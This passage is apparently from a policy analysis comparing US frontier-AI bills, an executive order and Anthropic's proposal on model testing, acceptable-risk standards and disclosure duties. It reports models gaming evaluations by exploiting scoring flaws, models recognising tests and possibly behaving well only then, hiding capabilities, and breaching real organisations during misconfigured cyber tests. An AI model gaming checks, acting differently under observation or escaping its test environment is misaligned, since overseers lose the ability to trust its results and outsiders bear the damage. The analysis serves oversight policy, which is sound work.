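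This approach allows very weak testing. Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to test each new model with one afternoon of multiple-choice biology questions. In California, the developer would keep that promise by running the questions. The FRONTIER Act could prevent this by requiring the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days of enactment and review them every year. The bill does not specify how demanding those requirements must be. Anthropic's proposal would require the developer to describe its evaluations and the standards behind them, and would rely on an outside evaluator to object if they were poor.

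The FRONTIER Act has the strictest timing rules of the three. Under the bill text on Rep. Trahan's House website, a large developer must explain how it reviews test results to decide whether to release a model and whether to use it internally. A developer that let its engineers use a model for three months before testing it would struggle to show that it had complied. SB 53 requires a similar review before release or extensive internal use, so a developer could run a small internal trial first. Under Anthropic's proposal, a system card is due when a covered model goes on general release, and the six-monthly risk report must include any internally deployed models that are substantially riskier than the public ones. A powerful model that a company started using internally in January might therefore first appear in a published assessment in June.

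Developers also change models after release. The FRONTIER Act would require a new transparency report for a "substantial modification", such as publishing a model's weights or adding a feature. But the bill defines a modification as substantial if it makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary, so the developer has to judge whether a change is risky before it knows whether the rule applies. The Under Secretary would have to write clearer criteria.

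The bill's lowest tier has a larger gap. Every frontier developer must report the catastrophic-risk assessments it carried out under its safety framework, but a company in this tier is not required to have a framework, so it could truthfully report that it had carried out no assessments.

None of the three texts names a particular test, a minimum number of hours or the expertise testers need, and none requires tests with the safeguards switched off. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, counts this as a strength of the FRONTIER Act, because detailed technical standards in a statute would not keep up with changes in capabilities and best practices. He is right about the statute, since Congress is unlikely to amend it every time a benchmark becomes too easy. But an agency could update requirements much faster. Without any minimum, the developer that cares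 least about safety chooses the weakest test.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would not let developers choose their own tests. The Energy Department would have 90 days from enactment to set up an evaluation program. Anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies a system trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would have to take part, whatever their revenue. They would have to provide the system's code, training data and weights on request, along with details of how they built it. A developer that did not comply could not release the system, including as open source, and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

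The department would offer standardized and classified tests. Its testers would need expertise comparable to that of sophisticated attackers, and would have to use jailbreaks at least as strong as those expected in the real world. None of the proposals under which developers test their own models requires this much. The department would give the developer a formal report on the risks it found.

The bill makes release depend on a developer participating in the program and supplying information. It does not define participation or require the department to finish its tests first, so a developer might enroll, deliver its weights and release the model the next day. This is looser than Biometric Update's description of the bill as forcing developers to submit models for testing before they reach the market, although that is clearly the bill's purpose. The bill also gives the department no power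 to block a release by a developer that has cooperated, even if the test results are bad. If the tests showed that a model gave a novice effective help with a pathogen, the department could recommend mitigations and inform Congress.

The bill would also require more than any test can deliver. Its "adverse AI incidents" include significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets, but such erosion depends on how millions of people and companies use a model over years. Its definition of a loss-of-control scenario includes any behavior contrary to a designer's or operator's instructions, which, read literally, covers a model that writes 600 words when told to write 500.

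The Senate bill's definition of deployment could also hinder outside testing, because it covers any access outside the developer's custody, with no exception for evaluation. The FRONTIER Act and SB 53 both exclude from "deploy" any access that a developer gives a third party mainly to evaluate a model, as CounselStack shows for the California law. Under the Senate bill, giving an independent laboratory an early copy to test might count as deployment, though a court could decide that testing is not "use in interstate or foreign commerce".

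The Energy Department is well suited to this work. It has long experience with national-security research and some of the world's most powerful computers. It could draw on classified knowledge of what real attackers can do, and it could run the same tests on every company's models. But it would collect the weights of the most capable American models, which would make it an obvious target for foreign spies, and the bill contains no specific rules for protecting the weights.

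The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Senator Marsha Blackburn has included a program with nearly the same name in a longer draft bill, according to the table of contents her office published.

### Testing by invitation

The federal government already tests frontier models when developers agree. The main civilian tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department that the administration recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its voluntary agreements with developers cover cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the National Law Review.

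CAISI is small for this job. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In early November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the administration had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office.

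Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, added a second channel. In May the administration had been considering mandatory clearance of some frontier models, which Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared to the Food and Drug Administration's reviews. But according to the signed order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance.

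The order instead directs several agencies to build a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. That release may come well before the public one, although many summaries describe the period as 30 days before public release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

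The order selects models by what they can do, which is one advantage over the compute thresholds in state law. A small distilled model that is very good at hacking could be a covered frontier model under the order even if its training compute was far below 10^26 FLOP. But the order covers only cyber capabilities, so it does not address the risk of a novice using a model to develop a pathogen.

Outsiders cannot tell how well the system works. The White House had finished the testing framework by the beginning of August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to release results or disclose which companies took part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive".

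Some secrecy is reasonable, since developers can train models to do well on questions they have seen, and a published list of hacking tasks would interest criminals. But the government can keep the tests secret and still publish the rules. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points to export controls, under which the government long published technical limits such as encryption key lengths while keeping its assessment methods classified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes using federally funded research centers as outside assessors because they do not depend on developers' money.

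The arrangement may also not be entirely voluntary. De Mooy notes that in the eight weeks after the order, the government used export controls to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days. She thinks the laboratories probably cooperate because resisting would harm them more than cooperating. If so, the government already has some power to compel testing, but without the published criteria or right of appeal that a statute could provide.

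Developers can still refuse testing in other countries. Anthropic says on its *Policy* page that it already sends models to CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute before deployment. But in September it declined to submit its latest model to the UK institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). A company may have good reasons to refuse, such as a tight schedule or security concerns, but under a voluntary system it does not have to give them.

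### What the tests can and cannot show

All of these designs rely on tests to predict reasonably accurately what a model would do in the world, but the evidence that tests do this is mixed.

The best direct evidence on whether AI helps people do biological work comes from a randomized trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks related to producing a virus. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the whole series, compared with about five in the other group (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

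This result is only mildly reassuring about the models in the trial. By a rough calculation, even if AI help had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to about 13%, a trial of this size would have failed to find a statistically significant difference about seven times in ten. The models also dated from mid-2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since. The trial ran from June to August, longer than the 30 days of access that Executive Order 14409 allows, so an agency relying on that access could not repeat it before a release.

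Cyber tests are faster because a model can attack a simulated network, called a cyber range, without harming anyone. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The result shows that the model could take over some weakly defended networks, but not whether it could take over a well-defended one, such as a bank's.

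Ten attempts are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since three successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Even a 7% rate would be worrying if an attacker could keep trying, because ten independent attempts would have about a 50% chance of producing at least one success. A threshold based on the average success rate would not reflect this cumulative risk, and none of the American texts specifies which measure to use.

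A model's test score can also depend on how evaluators count cheating. METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, found this with one model in June 2026. An agent might cheat by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. Its score is 70% if cheating counts as success, 50% if it counts as failure, and 62.5% if those tasks are left out. If the danger threshold were 60%, the developer would need stronger safeguards under the first and third scoring rules but not the second.

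A model that cheats by finding and exploiting flaws in its test is showing behavior that matters for loss of control, so evaluators should not treat the cheating only as noise. They can see it only if they examine the steps the model took. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that earlier methods looked only at the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight, and could miss a serious mistake along the way. A testing rule could address this with fairly little effort by requiring developers to keep complete records of test runs and report scores under each way of counting the cheating.

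Models can also often tell when they are being tested. In 2025 Needham and colleagues showed AI models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83, and a human comparison group scored 0.92. Later models may well be better at this. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test will look safer than it is. This matters most in tests for loss of control, which are meant to show how a model behaves when it thinks nobody is checking. It matters less in tests for biological risks, unless the model deliberately hides what it knows. Such hiding counts as "scheming behavior" under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, so the Energy Department would have to test for it, but the bill includes no suggested method.

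A test that finds a dangerous capability is usually more informative than one that finds none. Getting a working attack out of a model shows that the model can produce one, but testers may fail to get one because they had two weeks when an attacker will have a year, or because nobody has yet built better software around the model. A developer that wants to rely on a test that found no danger should therefore have to state how long the testers worked, what tools they had and whether the safeguards were off.

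Better tests before release would still miss some risks. Daniel Ho of Stanford, quoted in Biometric Update, calls such testing important but "not enough" and wants the government to also collect reports of harm after release.

### Keeping the tests themselves safe

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face the same month also began during a test. Both companies were doing roughly what a testing law would require, and people outside the companies suffered the damage.

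Testing for catastrophic risks creates a hazard that is hard to avoid entirely. To learn whether a model can break into computers, testers have to let it try, often with its refusals switched off and with nobody approving each step. If they set up the test incorrectly, a model capable of hacking can gain access to real systems. A law requiring more companies to run more of these tests would create more chances for such mistakes, especially at companies new to this kind of testing.

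The proposals offer little protection against a model breaking out of its own test. Anthropic's comes closest, with a security program for the whole development environment and a rule that outside evaluators must protect any privileged access they receive. But the program is meant to withstand "external and insider threats", which normally means hackers and disloyal employees, not a model that escapes. The FRONTIER Act requires a large developer to explain how it secures its model weights and responds to critical safety incidents. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department uses its test results to develop recommended "containment protocols", but the bill has no rules for containing the tests themselves.

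A general duty to manage catastrophic risk would not necessarily fill the gap either. Breaking into three organizations is serious, but it could cause far less harm than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A developer could reasonably conclude that a test that might disrupt a small company poses no catastrophic risk, and its safety framework might then not cover that test.

In October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued ten voluntary practices for responding to AI incidents during training and evaluation. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, they include watching for unexpected activity, shutting down undesired behavior, confirming containment before AI agents resume work and notifying the government.

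These practices mostly concern what to do once something has started to go wrong. A testing statute would also need rules for the setup:

- Tests of hacking ability should have no route to the public internet unless the developer can justify one in writing.
- Someone who did not build the test environment should check its configuration before the model starts.
- A person with the authority to stop the run should be watching it, with an automatic cutoff as a backup.
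- The developer should promptly tell any outsider whose systems the model reached, and pay for the damage.

The same rules should apply to outside evaluators and government testers, since a misconfigured test at the Energy Department would be as dangerous as one at a company.

Isolation makes some tests less realistic. An agent that cannot reach the internet cannot look up documentation or download tools as a real attacker would, so the test may understate what it can do. The artificial environment may also make it easier for the model to detect that it is being tested. Developers can make the test somewhat more realistic by copying useful websites into the closed environment, but this costs money and the copy is never complete. When a test needs a live connection, there is a strong case for requiring approval from an agency or an independent reviewer, because the people who bear the risk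 have not agreed to take part.

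## How much risk is acceptable, and who decides

A developer whose tests suggest one extra biological attack every 500 years must still decide whether that risk is acceptable. Lawmakers and companies have proposed four main ways to decide, and Senate negotiators have discussed a fifth. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) listed federal safety standards among the leading proposals in early December, but found no clear consensus in Congress on which core ideas could become law.

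| Text | Which risk is unacceptable | Who sets the level | Do benefits count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | A risk above the developer's own thresholds | The developer | If the developer chooses |
| Anthropic's proposal | A "significant" risk of catastrophic harm after safeguards | The developer or an outside evaluator, case by case | No |
| FRONTIER Act, very large tier | A risk that the expected benefits do not outweigh | Congress sets the test, and a licensed private body applies it | Yes |
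| Cantwell's plan | A risk that breaches federal standards | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Not stated |
| Senate duty of care | Reportedly, a risk the developer has not taken reasonable steps to prevent | Commerce Department, and probably the courts | Not stated |

### Thresholds that developers set themselves

SB 53 requires a large developer to keep to its own danger thresholds but lets the company decide where to set them. This approach is in force partly because stricter ones could not pass. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed to gain support, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law.

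The approach also has merits. Developers know more than anyone else about what their models can do, and they can replace an outdated threshold in weeks, which a legislature cannot. The law then requires them to keep promises they could otherwise have ignored.

But the company can also change the promise. In the earlier biological-weapons example, its model made novices 2.4 times as likely to complete laboratory tasks, which exceeded the company's threshold of 2. If the company raises the threshold to 2.5 before release, it can release the same model without the safeguards and still comply with its framework.

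Companies can easily change these documents, and often do. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary safety framework, lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026. The number of versions does not show whether the rules became looser or stricter.

Supporters of self-set thresholds can reply that companies would have to make these changes in public. The FRONTIER Act, which also lets developers choose their own thresholds, would require a large developer to publish a justification within 30 days after any significant change. That would embarrass a company that weakened its rules just before a launch, but the model could have been on sale for four weeks before anyone read the justification. Embarrassment is also a weak deterrent if competitors have loosened their rules.

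### A "significant" risk after safeguards

In Anthropic's proposal, one option for blocking or deterring unsafe models would base violations on the risk that remains rather than on the developer's promise. A developer would be in violation if its own risk assessment or an independent evaluation found that its models "pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm" in one of the four listed categories, even with safeguards in place. Under a further option, the government agency could not act on its own view of the risk.

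Under this standard, a developer could not excuse a dangerous model by pointing to how useful or profitable it is. The standard also sets no number, which avoids false precision in a field that Anthropic calls young.

"Significant" has no agreed meaning. A model might have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to an event that kills 10,000 people. One evaluator might call that risk insignificant because the event will almost certainly not happen this year. Another might call it significant because it averages ten deaths a year. Both would be judging the same evidence in good faith. The developer has a strong incentive to avoid the word in its own report, because using it could put the company in violation.

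Anthropic suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers. Random assignment would stop a company from picking the most lenient evaluator, but the evaluator would still not know which risks count as "significant". An agency could define the term by regulation, and the proposal leaves room for that. The agency would then be deciding how much risk is acceptable, which is close to what supporters of government standards want.

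### Benefits that outweigh the risk

The FRONTIER Act would give assessors a test they can at least write as a calculation. Very large developers would have to be assessed on whether they achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Under the bill text on Rep. Trahan's House website, this means enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both.

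Suppose a model brings $2 billion a year in benefits and could contribute to an event that kills 10,000 people. Comparing the two requires a dollar value for a life. The US Department of Transportation has in recent years used about $13 million when weighing the cost of safety rules against the deaths they would prevent. At that value, the event would cost $130 billion. Multiplying this by the event's yearly probability gives the expected annual loss.

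| Chance of the event each year | Expected loss per year | Result against $2 billion in benefits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $130 million | Passes |
| 1% | $1.3 billion | Passes |
| About 1.54% | $2 billion | Break-even |
| 2% | $2.6 billion | Fails |

The bill's definition and rulemaking provisions do not set a value for a life, so another assessor could use a different one. The Transportation Department's figure comes from studies of how much extra pay workers accept for slightly more dangerous jobs. Applying it to a single disaster with 10,000 deaths goes well beyond that evidence.

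The probability is a much bigger problem. The model passes if the annual chance of disaster is 0.1% and fails if it is 2%, but a year without a disaster is almost no evidence for either rate, because it has a 99.9% chance of occurring at the lower rate and a 98% chance at the higher one. The assessor would need about 190 years without a disaster to rule out the break-even rate with 95% confidence from that record alone.

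Testing before release only partly narrows the range of risk estimates, because the number of attackers remains a guess. If one assessor assumes ten times as many attackers as another and thinks the safeguards let through twice the share of them, their estimates differ by a factor of 20, which is the difference between 0.1% and 2%.

The bill also does not specify what an assessor should do when experts disagree. Suppose two equally credible experts put the yearly chance at 0.1% and 2%. An assessor could defend averaging the estimates, which gives 1.05% and an expected loss of about $1.4 billion, so the model would pass. An assessor could also defend requiring the model to pass on the higher estimate, in which case it would fail.

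The result depends even more on whether the assessor includes the worst scenarios. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing everyone in the United States, about 340 million people, would produce an expected loss of $4.4 billion, more than twice the benefits in the example. Some executives give far higher odds of disaster. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was a 1 in 4 chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", according to AP. His estimate was not for any single model or year, and it was not based on a test. If assessors attributed a tiny share of that risk to one model, they could fail almost any model, but if they dismissed it as speculation, they would leave out the largest danger.

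Benefits are hard to measure too. If customers could switch to a rival's model that is nearly as good, the new model might add only $100 million a year in benefits. It would then fail even at 0.1%. The bill does not specify whether "anticipated benefits" means all of a model's benefits or only its improvement over existing models, and it does not distinguish benefits to the public from the developer's profits.

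### Whether large benefits can excuse large dangers

A benefit-risk test can also approve very dangerous models. A model that brought $100 billion a year in benefits would pass even if it had a 50% chance each year of contributing to 10,000 deaths, because the expected loss would be $65 billion a year. Few people would accept that result. The people who died might never have used the model, while most of the benefits would go to its customers and owners.

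One objection to a risk limit that ignores benefits is that it could keep a model off the market even if the model would help researchers save 100,000 lives and had only a small chance of contributing to 1,000 deaths. Governments already make such trade-offs. For example, every US state allows cars, although road accidents kill roughly 40,000 Americans a year.

The bill also leaves some room for caution. It requires assessors to consider probability and magnitude but does not require them simply to multiply the two, so an assessor could give extra weight to the largest disasters. The Commerce Secretary's separate power to issue emergency orders requires a finding of imminent catastrophic risk and does not mention benefits, so the Secretary could suspend the $100 billion model if the danger were imminent. These protections are useful, but they depend on an assessor or official choosing to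 be stricter than the basic calculation.

A less obvious weakness is that the test compares total benefits with total risk, so a developer could leave out a very cheap safeguard and still meet the standard. Suppose the $2 billion model has a 1% yearly chance of contributing to the disaster, and a $5 million safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard would reduce the expected loss by $650 million, 130 times its cost. But the model passes without it, and the bill calls for assessors to recommend only the corrective actions "necessary to achieve acceptable levels" of mitigation. Congress could fix this by also requiring any safeguard whose benefit clearly exceeds its cost.

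Fathom, a nonprofit that has promoted independent verification of AI, supports the bill because it sets one public standard and lets licensed bodies compete on how to measure it. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that writing perfect, permanent rules will not work because AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. The government could revoke the license of a body whose methods failed in practice.

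That is a good argument for letting methods change, but it is less convincing as a way to find out who estimated the risk correctly. Even a model with a 2% yearly risk of disaster will usually go a year without one, so a careless assessor could keep its license for decades. The bill allows the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set minimum requirements for assessments and form expert panels on particular risks. The Under Secretary could use those powers to require assessors to use the same value for a life and handle disagreement in the same way, so that a developer's result did not depend on which assessor it hired.

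### Standards set by government

Senator Cantwell's plan would have NIST write risk-based standards for AI systems capable of causing catastrophic harm. According to MeriTalk, the risks include cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, loss of human control, and agents that escape secure test environments. Cantwell argues in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing* that federal agencies and the national laboratories must lead the testing because they have experts in cybersecurity, biodefense and nuclear security.

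Twenty organizations and five individuals made a similar demand in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September 2026. They want the government, "not AI companies", to set mandatory and enforceable safety standards. The signatories include Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), which published the letter, and groups as different as Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies. They argue that companies have released products that endanger users and have not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. They add that outsiders have no meaningful way to tell whether the companies follow their own safety commitments.

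The strongest argument for having government set the limit on acceptable risk is that the people exposed to a catastrophic risk have no say in a company's decision to accept it. An elected government can at least claim to act for them, and a single standard would prevent developers from competing by lowering their own standards.

Neither the letter nor Cantwell's plan specifies how much risk the standard should allow. NIST would have to choose a level, and would face the same uncertain probabilities as a private assessor. Government has set such levels elsewhere. Since 1986, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has aimed to keep nearby residents' risk of prompt death from a reactor accident below 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. Engineers can check a design against that goal using decades of data on how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has comparable data on AI models.

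Critics of government standards therefore worry that an agency would turn immature methods into law. If NIST required today's best biology questions, the requirement might remain long after the questions had stopped measuring anything useful. The Washington Examiner's *Trump AI framework puts ball in Congress's court* reasonably proposes that Congress write lasting principles into law and direct NIST to develop the testing methods. The test questions will need to change every year, but the acceptable chance of 10,000 deaths should not, because it is a judgment about values.

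This division of labor would still need an agency with enough staff and independence, and the Commerce Department's testing unit is small. If Congress acted before 2029, President Trump, who has encouraged the industry to police itself, would oversee the officials who wrote the first standards. A weak federal standard could be worse than none if it displaced stronger state laws, so the coalition wants states to keep the right to set stricter rules.

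Some members of Congress would ban certain capabilities rather than estimate the probability of a disaster. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would also pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. According to Crowell & Moring, its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without permission, and keep operating when a person tries to shut the system down. Tests can measure these abilities more directly than they can measure the chance of a disaster. But someone would have to decide how much a model must speed up research to meet the definition, and the ban would rule out a capable model even if its safeguards were excellent.

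### A duty of "reasonable" care

In September, negotiators in the Senate talks between Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were debating a different approach, Reuters reported. It was a "duty of care" that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). Under the proposal, the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps and could send government auditors to test their products (Reuters, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*). Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable".

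*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. The bipartisan Senate talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz has since said he hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*).

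American courts have long used the word "reasonable" to judge conduct that no legislature could describe in advance. In a well-known 1947 opinion, Judge Learned Hand compared the cost of a precaution with the probability and size of the harm it would prevent. Under that test, the developer that left out the $5 million safeguard would have acted unreasonably, even though its model passed the FRONTIER Act's benefit-risk test. A duty of care could therefore be stricter than the benefit-risk test when a cheap safeguard is available. It may be looser when no affordable safeguard exists, because a developer could argue that it had done everything reasonable and release a model that was still very dangerous.

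Courts usually decide what was reasonable after someone has suffered harm. A separate Senate bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, seems to work largely this way. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that it would make developers liable if they failed to implement reasonable safeguards against hacking when they knew, or had reason to know, what their agents could do. After a break-in at a small company, a lawsuit can compensate the victim and show other developers what courts expect. Lawsuits work much less well for a disaster that kills 10,000 people. Damages at $13 million per death would come to $130 billion, which could bankrupt the developer before most families received anything. A company that expects to go bankrupt with or without one more safeguard also has less reason to pay for it.

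The Commerce Secretary's reported power to demand proof would partly solve this problem, because a developer would have to defend its precautions before anyone died. Its value would depend on what proof the Secretary accepted. If the department published examples of adequate precautions and updated them after each serious incident, it would in effect set a government standard for developers to follow. Without such guidance, each company would submit its own idea of what was reasonable, much as developers in California now choose their own thresholds.

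## The duty to publish

Outsiders can judge a developer's danger thresholds and risk estimates only if they can read them. The American texts would have developers publish most of this information on their websites, while the EU's Code of Practice has them send it mainly to a regulator.

The biological-weapons example shows how the three public documents differ. In its safety framework, a developer states a general rule, such as treating a model as dangerous if novices succeed at laboratory tasks twice as often with it as without it. In a system card, the developer reports one model's results, such as 24 of 100 novices succeeding with it and 10 of 100 without it. In a risk report, the developer assesses all of its models together, with their safeguards, and might conclude that they add one attack every 500 years.

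### What each document must contain

Under the bill text on Rep. Trahan's website, a large developer's safety framework must state its danger thresholds and explain how it tests models against them. It must also cover how the developer uses outside testers, protects model weights, responds to incidents and handles internal governance. The developer must publish the framework within a year of enactment or within 90 days of becoming a large developer, whichever is later. SB 53 requires nearly the same contents, but has a separate item on the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around its developer's oversight.

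Anthropic's proposal has a shorter list. The developer would have to describe how it evaluates and mitigates each of the four enumerated risks, name the models the document applies to, explain how it makes decisions and changes the document, and name the corporate officer primarily accountable for carrying it out. The list does not expressly include danger thresholds, so a developer could describe its tests at length without specifying which results would stop a release.

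The FRONTIER Act calls the system card a "transparency report". It must include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions, as well as each catastrophic-risk assessment made under the safety framework, its results and the role of any outsiders. The bill has no separate item for capabilities, so they would appear only to the extent that the developer's risk assessments covered them, although the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the document as a report on the model's capabilities. Anthropic's version includes capabilities, limitations and "observed model behaviors", so a developer that caught its model cheating on tests would have to mention it even if the cheating posed no catastrophic risk.

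Only Anthropic's proposal includes a public risk report. At least every six months, a developer would describe the threats it tracks, what its models can do in each of the four risk categories, its safeguards and the risk that remains. The risk report is the only one of the three documents that would regularly give the public an overall assessment of how dangerous a company's models are. The closest equivalent in the FRONTIER Act would come from an outside assessor and would cover only very large developers.

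| Text | Safety framework | Report on one model | Developer's report on all its models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's proposal | Public | Public, if the model is materially more capable or less safeguarded | Public, at least every six months |
| FRONTIER Act | Public, for large developers; reviewed yearly | Public, for each new or substantially modified frontier model | Not public |
| SB 53, and the RAISE Act as amended | Public, for large developers; reviewed yearly | Public, for each new or substantially modified frontier model | Not public |
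| EU Code of Practice | To the AI Office; public summary if needed | To the AI Office; public summary if needed | None |

Companies that sign the EU Code send their full safety framework and a detailed "Model Report" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They generally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They publish summaries only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. The AI Office therefore gets more detail than an American reader would, but European researchers and journalists may see very little.

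### A cheaper model that is no more capable

Suppose a developer that already sells a flagship model releases a new one at a tenth of the price. The developer trained the new model from scratch with 2×10^26 FLOP. The new model does slightly worse than the flagship on biology and hacking tests and has the same safeguards.

Anthropic's proposal would not require a system card in this case. It requires one only when a developer puts a covered model on general release and, in at least one of the four risk categories, the model either is materially more capable than anything the developer has deployed before or has materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of comparable or greater capability. The FRONTIER Act and SB 53 would require a report because the model is new and above the compute threshold. In Europe, the AI Office would receive a Model Report, but the developer could skip the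 public summary if the model qualified as "similarly safe or safer".

OpenAI made a similar decision in April 2025, when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card. It said the model was not a frontier model. That could well be a sufficient reason under Anthropic's test. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would depend on whether the model's training compute, which OpenAI has not published, exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

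Anthropic's narrower rule spares developers from writing a long document that mostly repeats the last one. But lowering a model's price can increase risk even when its capability stays the same. In the earlier cyberattack example, a criminal whose model succeeds 7% of the time has about an even chance of success if he can afford ten attempts. At a tenth of the price he can afford a hundred, and success is almost certain. Under Anthropic's proposal, the public might not read about this until the next risk report, up to six months later. The FRONTIER Act requires no such report, so it needs the broader rule for system cards.

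The broader rule would still miss a cheap model that the developer distilled from the flagship with less compute than the threshold.

A program that scans every conversation costs about the same to run whether the model behind it is cheap or expensive, so developers are often more tempted to drop it from a cheap product. Under Anthropic's condition about weaker safeguards, a developer that did so would probably have to publish a system card, even if the cheap model was less capable than its flagship.

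The condition about greater capability is easier to avoid, perhaps by accident. If a developer releases five models, each 4% better at hacking tests than the one before, it could plausibly call each improvement immaterial and publish no new system card. Yet the fifth model would be about 22% better than the one that preceded the first. Legislators could prevent this by requiring developers to compare each model with the last one that had a system card, instead of the last one released.

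Anthropic's explanation of the duty is also broader than its recommended provision. Under the explanation, developers would publish a card "whenever they release a covered model or add a major new capability", which would include the cheap substitute for a flagship model. In its July 2025 plan, the company similarly proposed a card at deployment and an update after any substantial revision. A legislature that borrowed from the 2026 proposal would have to choose between the provision and the broader explanation.

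The texts also differ on what counts as a release. In Anthropic's text, the duty begins with "general access", so a developer could sell a powerful hacking model to 50 banks for months without publishing a system card, although the next risk report would have to cover it. In the FRONTIER Act, the duty begins when any third party gets the model for use. The developer may postpone publication if the customers have agreed to confidentiality for security reasons, but it must send the report to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security by the time the customers get access.

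People deciding whether to use a model at launch cannot consult a system card that is published later. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, describing the release as experimental, and published its model card about three weeks later. The FRONTIER Act and SB 53 require publication before or at deployment, and neither makes an exception for experimental releases.

### A model that the company keeps for itself

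If a developer trained a model much better at AI research than anything it sells, and gave access only to its own engineers, the FRONTIER Act would not require it to publish a transparency report. That duty applies when a developer deploys a model, which the Act defines as giving it to a third party. The developer would explain in its safety framework how it decides whether to use models internally, but it would not have to name this one.

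The government would learn more than the public, since a large developer would have to send the Under Secretary a confidential summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months. For a very large developer, the outside assessment would also cover internal models, and a redacted version would be published online. Other large developers could keep their internal models entirely out of public view.

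SB 53 leaves a similar gap, because developers send their summaries confidentially to a state agency. The EU Code is unlikely to do much to close it, because the AI Act's duties for these models depend mainly on whether a provider places them on the European market.

Anthropic's proposal would require the developer to disclose the model in its next risk report if it was "substantially riskier" than the ones on sale. This is the strongest public disclosure rule for internal models in any of these texts, but it leaves the comparison to the developer. A large gain in automated research should be enough to require disclosure, because automated research is one of the four categories, even though an engineer might argue that a research model that cannot design pathogens is no riskier than the public chatbot.

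Trahan reportedly plans disclosure duties for AI systems that help build their successors, and these could narrow the gap. Without the full text, it is unclear whether the disclosures would go to the public or only to the government.

### What a developer may remove

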